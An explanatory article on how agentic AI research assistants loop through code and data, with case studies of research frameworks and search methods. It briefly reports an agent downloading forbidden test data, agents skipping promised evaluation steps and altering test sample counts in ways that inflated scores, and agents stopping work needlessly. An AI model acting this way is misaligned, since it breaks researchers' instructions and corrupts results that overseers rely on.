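# Agentic AI research assistants: how they work through data and code, and what they change in scientific work

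## What an agentic research assistant is

An agentic research assistant is a software system that works on a research question by running code on data, reading the result and choosing what to do next. It may continue for minutes or days before reporting back. It is built around a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (roughly a word or part of one) from everything before it. The same model can also power an ordinary chatbot. A researcher who asks a chatbot for a script to estimate whether free school lunches raise attendance gets back code that the model has never run. The script may refer to a column that the data file lacks, or drop half the schools without an error message, and the researcher has to notice. An agentic assistant runs the script. If the output lists 400 schools where the file holds 800, that number is added to the text from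 which the model produces its next step, which might be to check how the code matched schools across two tables.

A project consists of many such steps, and a wrong number early on affects everything after it. An assistant that handles most steps well can therefore still deliver a wrong or unfinished study.

### The model and the software around it

On its own, a language model only produces text. A tool call is text the model writes in an agreed format to request an action, such as running a command or searching a database. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the output to what the model reads next. The harness also supplies files and memory and sets limits, such as which folders the model may change.

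An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, receives its result and chooses again, until it stops. The cycle of planning, acting, reading the output and revising is the loop, and one complete pass from instruction to final report is a run. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex comes to a stop: the model no longer requests tool calls and writes a message to the user instead, which may be an answer or a follow-up question. (Bolin also uses "agent" for the harness itself, so the word needs some care in engineers' accounts.)

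Everything the model considers at one time must fit in its context window, including both the text it reads and the text it writes. The largest windows now hold millions of tokens, according to Karjus's *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026). Long runs can still fill them, because every new request includes the record of earlier tool calls and outputs.

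### Three levels of use

Instructors at the University of Virginia, in a 2026 lecture on AI agents, sort scientists' use of language models by how much work the scientist hands over. At the lowest level, the scientist uses the model to look something up, such as which standard errors suit data on pupils grouped within schools, and then applies the answer. In this single-turn use, the model takes no action and receives no results to respond to.

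One level up, the researcher directs the work and the model helps with a particular step. For example, it might write and run the code that merges attendance records with lunch records. The researcher then inspects the merged table and decides what to do next.

At the highest level, the researcher delegates a sequence in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. The agent receives the files and the question. It finds that one district has no attendance data for 2019, looks for another source, finds none, and leaves that year out of the comparison. Nobody specified these steps beforehand. Researchers can use the same product at all three levels, so readers can learn little about how much was delegated from the name of the software in a methods section.

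*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes an arrangement in which agents survey the literature, write the code, analyse the data and draft the text under human direction. The researcher supplies the idea, controls quality and stays accountable. In the paper's table of who does what, the AI does all of these tasks under full automation, and accountability is listed as "unclear".

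The Virginia instructors call the scientific method "structurally identical" to the agent loop, with the hypothesis as the plan and the experiment as the action. The parallel explains why a single model call cannot carry out a study, since each experiment's outcome has to shape the next experiment. It holds less well for checking results because, as the instructors note in the same lecture, programmers can run a test suite on code, but no such suite exists for a new scientific claim.

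### Why a fixed pipeline is not an agent

In an agentic system, a language model's output can determine which operation comes next. By contrast, a researcher might classify 50,000 newspaper articles by topic with a short program that sends each article to a model with the same instructions, collects the labels and runs a regression on them. The program calls the model 50,000 times, but no answer changes what the program does next. Karjus describes this as the difference between adaptive and fixed control flow.

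Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, makes the same distinction but calls the fixed kind a "workflow". Researchers more often use that word for the linked steps of a project and who does each one, and that sense is more useful for asking what agents change.

A pipeline is often the better choice. For labelling, Karjus recommends a separate model call for each item, so that one judgement cannot influence the next, and adds that an agent can easily set up this pipeline. Anthropic advises using agents only for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, because agents cost more and their errors can compound.

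Agents also differ in how much structure their designers impose. The Virginia lecture compares two particle physics systems. HEPTAPOD, from Fermilab, checks every tool call against a fixed format and waits for human approval at critical points. JFC, by Moreno and colleagues at MIT and CERN, provides the coding agent Claude Code with the data, a library of earlier papers and a place to run code, and lets the agent decide the plan. HEPTAPOD's tighter structure makes it easier to audit and reproduce, while JFC adapts to analyses its designers did not foresee.

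### The steps of an empirical project

In the school-lunch study, the workflow starts with a question narrow enough to answer and a search of the literature for earlier findings. The researcher then gathers attendance files from the districts, the dates on which each district introduced free lunches, and perhaps census figures on income. Cleaning turns these into one usable table, which means reconciling school names, removing duplicates and deciding what to do about missing values. The researcher next runs the main analysis, then does robustness checks, repeating the analysis under other reasonable choices to see whether the result holds. Finally, the researcher writes up the study, and colleagues and then a journal's referees review it. Each step leaves intermediate outputs, such as a cleaned table, a plot or a log.

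Real projects double back. A strange plot sends the researcher to the cleaning code, and a referee's objection can reopen the question itself.

The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Here it might be the average change in days attended per year that free lunches cause among primary pupils in the districts that adopted them. A specification is one full set of analytic choices: which data, variables, controls and statistical model. A control variable is a characteristic that the model holds constant so that the groups being compared do not differ in it. Family income would be one, since poorer districts may adopt free lunches earlier and also have lower attendance. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) controlled for career stage, discipline and the week of the survey response when it compared the output of researchers who use coding agents with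 that of researchers who do not.

A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in an estimate as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of many repeated samples. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect and the model's other assumptions held. Many fields call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Both numbers are calculated for one specification, so they don't reflect how much the answer would change if another researcher made different but equally defensible choices.

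### A short history

Attempts to automate discovery with computers go back at least to the early 1970s. The pattern behind current agents dates from October 2022, when *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a language model alternate between written reasoning and actions. At step $t$, the model has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the record of all observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far, and draws its next action from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. ReAct enlarged the set of possible actions from $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. A "thought" from $L$ changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation, but it stays in the context and so affects later actions.

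Yao and colleagues gave a Google model access to Wikipedia searches and compared it with the same model reasoning unaided. With searches, the model scored 60.9% on a fact-checking test, up from 56.3%, but it did slightly worse on questions that require facts from several articles, scoring 27.4% against 29.4%. In a hand-labelled sample from the second test, invented facts or reasoning made up 56% of the failures without searches and none of those with them. Reasoning errors made up 16% of failures without searches but 47% with them, and in some of the cases with searches the model got stuck repeating the same step.

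Laboratory agents came next. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024; preprint April 2023) introduced ChemCrow, which connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools. ChemCrow planned and executed the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts. In December 2023, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* introduced Coscientist, in which GPT-4 designed and ran a standard family of reactions with little human input. Coscientist is a different system from Google's later Co-Scientist.

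*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that produced whole machine-learning papers, rather than single experiments, for less than 15 dollars each. The system was partly a pipeline, since it moved from ideas to experiments to write-up in a fixed order. It acted as an agent during the experimental phase, when a coding assistant received each result, took notes and re-planned the next experiment, up to five times, with up to four attempts to repair code that failed. The claim that some of the papers would meet the acceptance standard of a leading conference is based on an automated reviewer, which Lu and colleagues had tested against past conference decisions, and not on acceptance by human referees. Feng and Liu also cite a later evaluation in which a substantial fraction of the system's experiments failed because of coding errors.

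In 2025 researchers began to adopt general coding agents. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex that April, and Anthropic's Claude Code became the most common choice among the social scientists Anthropic surveyed in early 2026. Companies built these tools for programmers, but a system that edits files and runs commands can clean a dataset as readily as it can fix a bug. Brookings' *The train has left the station* describes its contributors using coding agents, within a single month, for jobs such as turning a basic implementation of a statistical method into fully working software. Of the 1,260 respondents to Anthropic's survey, 81% had used AI in research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. Anthropic offered participants Claude accounts, which probably attracted people who were already curious.

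### Products in use in late 2026

The label "research agent" now covers systems that write literature reviews, produce full papers, draft peer reviews and do much else. Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, argue that counting the agents in a system reveals little about it. They instead compare systems by the phases of research they cover, the kind of document they produce and how their main claims can be checked.

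Coding agents remain the most general product. Besides Codex and Claude Code, Karjus lists the open-source Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. In workshops, Karjus asks the audience for a research question and has an agent such as Codex write a complete manuscript draft while the lecture continues, usually in under an hour. Karjus does not think a highly selective journal would accept the draft, though a low-impact one eventually might. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers wider use, drawing on 207,000 research sessions.

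Scientific workbenches add the databases and programs of particular fields. Anthropic released Claude Science on 30 June 2026, and *The Claude Science product guide* (2026) still listed it as a beta in August. TechRadar's *Anthropic launches "AI workbench" for scientists using Claude*, citing the company's FAQ, notes that it is an app and not a new model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), a coordinating agent has access to more than 60 skills and connectors for genomics, structural biology and similar fields, and can start other agents. A reviewer agent looks for incorrect citations, numbers with no traceable origin and figures that do not match their code. Each figure comes with the code and software environment that produced it. The app runs on the laboratory's machines and asks before using new computing resources. Poltorak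 (2026), in *Researchers say Anthropic's release of Claude Science will help speed up drug discovery*, presents it as a response to GPT-Rosalind, a drug discovery model that OpenAI released in April.

The launch announcement includes reports from early users. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, had about ten long literature reviews in hand, each of a kind that could previously take the team up to two years. Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, said one type of genetic analysis took roughly a tenth of the time it had before, and Francis's group validated the results independently. Anthropic chose these examples, and neither comes from a controlled comparison.

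Both scientists gave a more mixed account to Mackenzie, in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*. Francis said the tool's suggestions for next steps very often included the three Francis had in mind, plus a couple of others, some of which led nowhere. The tool also refused some prompts about herpesviruses and brain tumours on biosecurity grounds. Lecoq's team had to check its reviews carefully for mistakes, and it could not read papers behind paywalls. Lecoq also found it weak at judging a study's quality, as opposed to counting how many studies support an idea. Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne, liked being able to see the code and the reason for each step, but feared that laboratory heads short of grant money might use such tools instead of hiring. All three planned to keep using Claude Science.

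Hypothesis generators work on an earlier part of the project, choosing the question. AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, starts with a probability distribution for how plausible a hypothesis is, writes and runs code to test the hypothesis on a dataset, and updates the distribution. The size of the shift, called Bayesian surprise, is the score that guides the search for further hypotheses. According to the University of Virginia lecture, AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29% more surprising hypotheses across 21 datasets than strong alternative search methods did, and experts were surprised by 67% of the findings it had scored as surprising. A miscoded column can also produce a high score, so a high-scoring hypothesis is worth testing but may not be true.

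## How the assistant works through a project, step by step

Coding agents, scientific workbenches and hypothesis generators all run some version of the same loop. In pseudocode it looks like this:

```
context = standing instructions + research question + descriptions of the tools
context = context + model(context)           # the first plan

while turns, time and money remain:
    reply = model(context)                   # revised plan, then a tool call or a report
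    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply                         # the final report
    output  = harness runs the tool call
    context = context + reply + output
    if context is nearly full:
        context = standing instructions + summary of context + notes from disk

return model(context + "Budget spent. Report what is finished and what is not.")
```

On the first call, the model receives the instructions, the question and a description of each tool, and it returns a plan. On later calls, it also receives its own earlier replies and the output of every tool call so far. It then returns either another tool call, often with a sentence explaining the reason for it, or the report. If the model revises its plan, the new version appears after the old one in the context. The model keeps nothing between calls, so a fact that has dropped out of the context cannot affect the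 next step.

The data mostly stay on disk. The model receives what the code prints, such as a row count, the first five lines of a table or an error message. Whether anyone notices a fault therefore depends a good deal on what the code prints.

Some systems divide the loop among specialised calls, each given only part of the information. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes a biology system called Deep Research, whose data analysis agent has a planner and a code-writer. The planner reads the request, the accumulated notes and the list of finished steps. It can then reword the current step, move to the next one, or declare success or failure. The code-writer receives only the goal of the current step, the earlier code and the last error message, so it cannot recover relevant information that the planner leaves out of the goal.

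### An invented example: 2,140 rows for 2,000 workers

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know whether workers who took a training course earn more than those who did not. One file holds the annual wages of 2,000 workers, and another lists the courses they took.

| Turn | What the agent runs | What comes back | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count the rows in both files | 2,000 wage rows, 940 training rows | Attach training records to wages by worker number |
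| 2 | Merge the files, count the rows, compare average wages | 2,140 rows; trained workers earn $2,191 more | Set the estimate aside, since there are only 2,000 workers |
| 3 | Look for repeated worker numbers | None in the wage file; 140 numbers appear twice in the training file | Inspect the repeated records |
| 4 | Print the 140 pairs | 90 pairs are identical; 50 list two different courses | Reduce the training file to one row per worker, marked "trained" if the worker took any course |
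| 5 | Merge again, with a test that halts the script unless the result has 2,000 rows | 2,000 rows, of which 800 are trained workers | Re-estimate |
| 6 | Compare average wages | Trained workers earn $1,700 more | Report the figure and the rule for repeated records |

The first estimate was too high because the merge counted 140 workers twice, and those workers were unusually well paid. They earned $35,000 on average, against $31,000 for the other 660 trained workers and $30,000 for the untrained. Counting them once brings the trained average down from $32,191 to $31,700. (The remaining $1,700 is still only a difference between groups, and may reflect who signs up for training.)

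In single-turn use, the researcher would have run much the same merge and got $2,191, and the model would never have received the 2,140. A careful first script might have included the test from turn 5, but it would then have halted, and the researcher would have had to work out why.

The agent's success here depended on what its code printed, though. If the code in turn 2 had printed only the wage gap, the agent would have had no sign of the duplicates and would have carried the error into the report. The agent could also have passed the test in turn 5 while losing information. Deleting one record from each pair at random would produce the same 2,000 rows and $1,700, but the data would no longer show that 50 workers took two courses, which a study of whether a second course helps would need. How to treat repeated records is a research decision, and the researcher can review it only if the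 agent reports it.

### Repair, and when to stop

Many failures are easier to spot than a duplicated row because they crash the script. The harness then returns the error message to the model, which writes a corrected script. The designer has to decide how many times the model may retry.

*An agentic framework for autonomous scientific discovery in cancer pathology* (Trost, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARK, a system that invents measurements that might predict how a tumour will behave, such as the number of lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) near tumour cells, and writes code to take them from microscope images. The harness tries each script on ten image tiles from a single slide, each covering a square millimetre of tissue. If the script crashes, a reviewing agent receives the original task, the script and the error message, and can revise the script up to three times before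 the system marks the idea as failed. A script that takes more than 60 seconds on the ten tiles also goes to the reviewer, with a request for a faster version.

This process turned 99.2% of the proposed measurements into executable code. Filters for speed and reproducibility then reduced the 618 ideas to 475, which yielded 2,368 measurements. Trost and colleagues removed measurements that largely duplicated one another, leaving 1,115.

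The 99.2% figure measures only whether the code runs. A script that counts the wrong cells can still pass the ten-tile test, and Trost and colleagues found on closer review that some measurements may need refinement. They compared the measurements with patients' outcomes only afterwards and did not feed the results back to the agents, because such open-ended workflows are costly. SPARK is therefore largely a fixed pipeline with a small repair loop.

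The task was also well prepared. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) points out that SPARK could build its ideas only from a few cell types and tissue compartments, which came from a preprocessing step based on pathologists' annotations. An agent working with raw files from six hospitals would probably need more than three rounds of repair.

In Deep Research, the data analysis agent returns to the planning step after a set number of failed attempts. That step can reformulate the goal or end the analysis as a failure. This keeps the agent from endlessly repairing a script whose approach cannot work, such as merging files on a column that one of them lacks.

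A limit can also cut off work that needed only one more fix. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Zuse Institute Berlin, reports that agents often took a crash as evidence against the method. When one run exhausted the computer's memory, the agent concluded that the method "doesn't scale". When it investigated further, it found that the code was building a large, unnecessary matrix. Without the matrix, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline.

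Agents also stop when nothing has gone wrong. Zimmer and colleagues' agents kept pausing to ask whether to continue while many experiments were still on the list. They discarded ideas as too slow to implement, even though writing the code typically took under a minute.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much stopping early can hurt an agent's results. In one task, coding agents built a program to sort variable stars into seven classes, scored by its average accuracy across the classes. An agent given a single prompt reached 80.9%. An agent in a loop that kept sending it back to the same goal reached 84.1%, slightly above a model built on features that experts had designed by hand. In a second task, predicting how mutations alter proteins, the median rank correlation between prediction and measurement was −0.10 after a single session and 0.53 with the loop,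 using the same Claude model. The looped agents also used more computation, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from persistence alone.

The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a page in a Harvard handbook, advises giving every loop a stopping criterion and a budget. In its fully autonomous mode, Deep Research stops after 20 cycles by default, or earlier if the planner proposes no further steps. Weidener and colleagues treat an empty plan as a sign that the system has met its objective. It could also mean that the model has failed to generate a useful next step, and the harness cannot distinguish the two cases.

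An outside check makes a firmer criterion. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on agents writing security software in a programming language called SPARK, unrelated to the pathology system of the same name. A program called GNATprove tests mathematically whether the code meets its specification, and the agent works until the proof succeeds. The agents completed every module attempted, and replacing OpenAI's model with Anthropic's partway through made no observable difference to quality. The only abandoned attempt was a brief try at proving P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. No check could measure partial progress, so the agent had nothing to work towards. Most empirical questions fall between these cases, because a script can test some things, such as the row count, but not whether the comparison group was sensible.

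### How a project outlasts one context window

When a long project nearly fills the context window, the harness usually replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Zimmer and colleagues describe this as inherently lossy. Afterwards the agent may forget earlier details, miss important observations or retry approaches that already failed. They also tried autonomous compaction and saw no benefit. In the wage example, a reasonable summary might read "merged wages and training, 2,000 workers, gap $1,700". This omits the 50 workers with two courses and the reason for the one-row rule.

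The remedy is to keep the project outside the conversation. Scripts, cleaned tables and plots are already files. The agent can send long outputs to a log file and read only the last lines unless something looks wrong. It also needs notes, which different systems organise differently.

Deep Research's data analysis agent keeps two kinds of notes. Rules come from documentation and state how an analyst must treat the data. Context items come from running code, and the system labels each one as schema (how the data are organised), fact (a computed value) or caveat (a warning). For the wage study, the schema note would record that a worker number can appear more than once in the training file, the fact would be the 800 trained workers, and the caveat would concern the 50 who took two courses. The labels help because people summarising in a hurry tend to keep the facts and leave out the caveats.

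Notes also become outdated. If the agent wrote "merged file has 2,140 rows" in its log at turn 2 and never corrected it, it could rely on that count in a later session. Deep Research solves this problem by letting new findings overwrite old notes, though this creates the smaller problem that a mistaken finding can overwrite a correct note.

Queen and colleagues planted false figures in a coding agent's claims and had a second agent audit the claims against the working files. In two of nine audits, the second agent missed an inflated score because several summaries on disk mixed results from different versions of the model.

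*ScienceFlow* (2026) argues that a text summary cannot faithfully rebuild the state needed to resume work, which includes code, datasets, trained models and half-finished computations. Its system therefore saves checkpoints, which are validated copies of the whole workspace.

Checkpoints also let researchers return to an earlier point in a project. In one of Queen and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the data reserved for the final test, despite instructions to avoid it. The team traced the download to a particular round, restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and resumed at round 6. Without the checkpoint, they would have had to start again or work out which later results depended on the forbidden data.

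Standing instructions are a file that the agent reads at the start of every session, so they suit rules that always apply. Agents use skills for knowledge that matters only in certain tasks. Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, describe a skill as a reusable bundle of guidance and resources that an agent opens when a particular kind of task comes up. A skill is a folder with at least one text file, and it may also hold scripts, templates and references. A laboratory could write a skill for merging administrative records that includes the row-count test.

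Agents can maintain their own skill files. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, the agent's first skill file came from an AI-generated report on how to write and prove code in the language. After each project the agent added what it had learned, so the next project started from a better file. A wrong lesson would also carry over to later projects. In this case it would mostly have wasted time, because the prover rejects a faulty proof whatever the skill file recommends. No equivalent check would catch a bad habit in handling missing data.

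Subagents are another way to keep the context from getting crowded. The main agent hands a task, such as a literature search, to a second agent with its own context window and gets back a short report. If the subagent reads 60 abstracts, they never enter the main context. In DiscoveryAgent, a director sends out queries in this way and a review agent periodically criticises the process. *The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant in which a planning stage splits the task and assigns an agent to each part. A control agent then records the status of each part before moving to the next.

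The report that comes back is also a summary and can lose the same kinds of detail. The Kempner Institute warns that extra agents add overhead and pass errors along, and suggests that researchers compare one agent with several on their own task before adopting the more complicated setup.

### A general framework: The Agentic Researcher

Zimmer and colleagues combined most of these techniques into a framework that runs on ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The researcher supplies a question, criteria for judging the answer, tools, data, and any prior work, including failed approaches. The agent asks clarifying questions, writes project-specific instructions into the standing file, and drafts a plan. Once the researcher approves it, the agent works alone in a sealed-off part of the computer, where it cannot damage anything else.

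The agent takes each experiment through eight steps: explore, plan, implement, evaluate, analyse, record, commit and iterate. "Record" means adding an entry to a single running report, with the goal, hypothesis, method, files changed, results, analysis and next steps. "Commit" means saving the code in Git, a system that keeps every earlier version, with a label giving the experiment's number and main result. A separate to-do file lists open questions and unverified claims. After a context reset, the agent first re-reads the report, the to-do file and the Git history.

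The assistant works under ten standing rules, which Zimmer and colleagues call commandments. Each rule responds to a failure they had seen or a known weakness of language models. They wanted a person or an agent to be able to check whether each rule had been followed, so they wrote "change exactly one variable per experiment" rather than "be rigorous."

| Rule | Failure behind it |
|---|---|
| Never break a promise | The agent announced a full evaluation, then skipped steps |
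| Never manipulate evaluation | To save time, the agent changed the number of test samples, which happened to improve the score |
| Never fabricate citations | Models produce plausible references that do not exist |
| Complete all autonomous work before reporting | The agent stopped to ask permission with work still on its list |
| Make it work before moving on | The agent blamed the method for an ordinary bug |
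| One variable per experiment | The agent combined a successful change with a new idea, so nobody could tell which one helped |
| Evaluate in tiers, from a quick test to the full one | Full tests after every small edit waste time, and toy tests can sink good ideas |
| Bound your expectations | The agent reported a small gain as a success without working out how large a gain was possible |
| Record everything, failures included | Results disappeared when the context was compacted |
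| Verify before claiming | A formula with a missing factor of two gave plausible results |

The rules can conflict. "Make it work before moving on" keeps the agent from giving up too early, but it gives the agent no reason to abandon a hopeless method. Zimmer and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long, especially when the research plan lacks detail. They rely on the researcher to check the report periodically and redirect the work.

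Six case studies followed, three on language models and three in mathematics. In the longest, the agent spent more than 20 hours without human intervention looking for a better way to train a small language model. It ran more than 40 experiments and improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 5% over a recent training method called Muon. About three points of that came from rescaling a quantity before each update. The other two came from weight decay, a standard technique that the codebase's version of Muon lacked. Testing one change at a time separated this ordinary gain from the more interesting one due to rescaling. The agent also found three recent papers with related ideas, and Zimmer and colleagues do not vouch that its combination is new.

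The next project began with a method that shrank language models but sometimes failed badly. The agent established that the method was mathematically flawed and could not be fixed. While investigating, it noticed that shrinking weakened some parts of the network far more than others, and devised a ten-line correction that lowered perplexity by 18 to 50% across five model sizes. An early calculation of the best achievable result showed that the correction captured 92% of the possible gain, so there was little point in looking for a more sophisticated one.

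The third study was about the order in which a compression method processes the columns of a model's weights. Reordering them cut perplexity by 74% on one model and 0.1% on another, a difference that testing on a single model would have missed. A bug initially gave one variant a perplexity of 437, bad enough to suggest that the idea itself had failed. The agent found the bug, and the corrected version scored 9.22. Nine of the 24 experiments had negative results, which the agent also documented.

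In mathematics, the agent worked on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which minimises a function over a restricted set of points. Earlier researchers had proved that on certain curved sets, described by a number $p$, the error after $T$ steps shrinks at least as fast as $1/T^{p/(p-1)}$. The agent proved that for $p \geq 3$ the error shrinks no faster than this in the worst case, so the known rate cannot be improved. It had first tried to adapt an existing construction, but that failed. It recorded the failure, then simulated the algorithm and saw the points alternate in sign and settle onto a simple curve. This pattern suggested the proof that worked. The question remains open for $p$ between 2 and 3.

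The other two results were more modest. A new theorem for pruning the search in a class of optimisation problems cut the number of search steps by up to 18.9%, but it made no difference on most of the 33 test problems. Before implementing the theorem, the agent ran checks that caught a bound it had derived the wrong way round. In a study of electricity networks, a directed search found a seven-node network with 192 possible operating states, while random sampling had found at most 120 in 1.4 million samples.

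These outputs are substantial for a framework that consists of text files added to a commercial coding agent. But its developers chose the problems and ran all six projects with the rules in place, so the results cannot show how much the rules contributed. Zimmer and colleagues present the agent's reports as records of progress, not papers ready for publication. An expert still has to check the proofs and establish what is new.

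### A harness for one field

Kim and colleagues took the opposite approach with AutoOPT and built expert knowledge of one narrow subject into the harness. AutoOPT searches for the fastest possible gradient-based method for a given class of functions. Such methods use a function's slope to step towards its minimum. The researcher works with an ordinary coding agent, which loads a separate skill for each of the three automated stages. Another skill records the goals, findings and next actions in a versioned folder, so a new session can continue the work.

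In AutoOPT, the agent first interviews the researcher until the problem is specified well enough that another expert could write down every constraint without making further choices. It then derives the mathematics and waits for approval before writing code that searches numerically for the best step sizes. In the second stage, a frontier model looks for a formula that fits the numerical results and drafts a proof. AutoOPT labels the model's output a "candidate".

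The third stage is translating the theorem and proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A second program confirms which statements the proof establishes and which assumptions it relies on. The researchers then compare the formal statement with the one in their paper, because Lean will accept a valid proof of a weaker claim than the one they intended. They interpret the result and write it up themselves.

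One product was a new method with the guarantee

$$G_N^2 \le \varpi^4 \cdot \frac{(LD)^2}{(N+1)^4}.$$

Here $G_N$ is the size of the slope, which is zero at a minimum, after $N$ steps. On the right, $L$ limits how quickly the slope can change, $D$ is the distance from the starting point to a minimum and $\varpi \approx 2.622$ is the lemniscate constant. No method can improve on the fourth power of $N$, which an earlier scheme had already reached, but the new method lowers the constant in front from 64 to about 47. AutoOPT also found the formula for a second method that mathematicians had known only as tables of numbers. Kim and colleagues ran the agents from a laptop with a $200-a-month subscription.

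In The Agentic Researcher, the agent must "verify before claiming" but devises its own checks, so a person must still read the proof. AutoOPT verifies the logic of a proof mechanically, leaving people to judge whether the theorem says the right thing and whether it matters. But AutoOPT has a narrower scope. Its numerical stage covers only methods of one mathematical form, while Zimmer and colleagues used one framework for language models, optimisation and power grids. Few empirical fields have a mechanical checker like Lean, so a similar harness for labour economics could encode good practice in merging data and estimation but would have to leave its results marked "candidate".

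### Keeping the researcher in the exchange

AutoOPT stops for approval at fixed points, mostly to confirm that the work so far is correct. DiscoveryAgent has the researcher choose the direction. It divides a project into rounds, each devoted to one hypothesis, and the agents work alone within a round. Between rounds, an agent proposes new hypotheses based on the findings so far, and the researcher picks one, edits it or writes another. The researcher can also question the auditor about what happened in earlier rounds.

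An astronomer used the system for 16 rounds to identify nearby galaxies from images and brightness measurements. In round 6, a simple model using five brightness features outperformed early image-based models, and the astronomer and the system spent the next two rounds finding out why. In round 9, the system combined the images with the brightness features. One of these combined models, retrained and tested on a separate sample, scored a randomly chosen nearby galaxy higher than a randomly chosen distant one 97.1% of the time, compared with 95.4% for a model using images alone.

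Queen and colleagues ran the system on the protein task mentioned earlier, with and without steering by a machine-learning researcher who had worked on proteins. The median rank correlation was 0.551 with steering and 0.531 without, and the steered version did better on 134 of 217 datasets. A difference that consistent is unlikely to be due to chance, but it reflects one expert's choices on one problem, and the unsteered version still ranked third among 113 methods.

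Each Deep Research cycle takes minutes, so a researcher can respond within one sitting. In the semi-autonomous mode, an agent decides after each cycle whether to continue or pause, with a default limit of five cycles. It should pause when findings contradict each other, the request is ambiguous, the next steps lead in incompatible directions, or the same evidence supports competing conclusions. It should also ask before starting a heavy computation that nobody requested, and check in once further work would add little.

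This saves the researcher from approving routine steps, but it lets the model decide when to ask. In the wage example, an agent that did not treat the 50 workers with two courses as ambiguous would not ask about them. DiscoveryAgent's fixed pauses don't depend on the model detecting a problem, though the scientist still has to know what to look for. Weidener and colleagues tested only their data analysis agent, which answered 48.8% of the open questions correctly on BixBench, a set of realistic computational biology problems. They did not measure whether the pauses come at the right moments.

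## How repeated attempts turn computation into search

A single run of the loop often gives a wrong result on hard tasks. Deep Research, for example, answered just under half of its open test questions correctly. But a second run takes computer time rather than weeks of somebody's work. A researcher can let an agent work for longer, start ten runs side by side, or have a program produce thousands of candidate solutions and build on the best. Each approach turns the project into a search and needs a scorer, usually an automatic test that gives every candidate a number or a pass or fail.

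Five forms of search are common, and they differ mainly in what they keep.

| Form of search | What it keeps | What it discards | What the scorer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One longer run | The best version so far and notes on earlier attempts | Changes that do not improve the score | Decides whether the latest change stays |
| Independent parallel runs | Every result until the end, then one | All the other results | Picks the winner, once |
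| Tree search | Every version, with its score and its parent | Nothing | Helps decide which version the model revises next |
| Evolutionary search | A varied population of good programs | Programs that fail and most that score badly | Decides which programs survive to be modified |
| Tournament | A ranked list of hypotheses | Little, but weak hypotheses get less attention | Compares hypotheses in pairs |

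In most of these systems, a fixed procedure runs the search and the model only supplies candidates. *AgentDiscover* (2026) instead lets a coding agent run the search. The agent writes its own tools and experiments before it submits a candidate to the scorer. The system clears the agent's context from time to time, which saves money and helps the agent find new ideas.

### Independent attempts

Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability $p$. If the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

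$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

An agent that succeeds on one attempt in five ($p = 0.2$) has about an 89% chance of producing at least one correct answer in ten tries ($k = 10$).

Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can tell which answer is correct. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct, a researcher who picks one of ten at random still has a 20% chance. Taking the most common answer helps when the wrong attempts give different answers, but not when most of them make the same mistake. Even a fairly good scorer limits how often an accepted answer is correct. If it accepts every correct attempt and one in ten of the wrong ones, then out of 100 attempts it will accept 20 correct and 8 wrong. An accepted attempt is therefore correct 71% of the time, and only a better scorer, not extra attempts, can raise that figure.

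The formula also assumes independence, which is doubtful for runs of the same model with the same instructions and data. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time on half of its problems and never on the other half, perhaps because it always misreads the same kind of documentation, its average success rate is still 20%, but ten tries will solve only about 50% of the problems. Using different models or different starting ideas makes the attempts less alike, so later attempts are more likely to solve problems that earlier ones missed.

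### The autoresearch loop

The simplest way to use a scorer is to give it to a single agent and let the agent keep working. Karpathy (2026) released a version of this, *autoresearch*, with three main files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent must not change it. The second contains the code that trains a small language model, and the agent may change any of it. The third contains the researcher's instructions.

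Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes, which allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. The score is bits per byte, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on, so lower is better. If a change improves the score, the agent keeps it. Otherwise, the agent goes back to the previous version. The fixed time limit makes experiments comparable on one machine, though not between machines.

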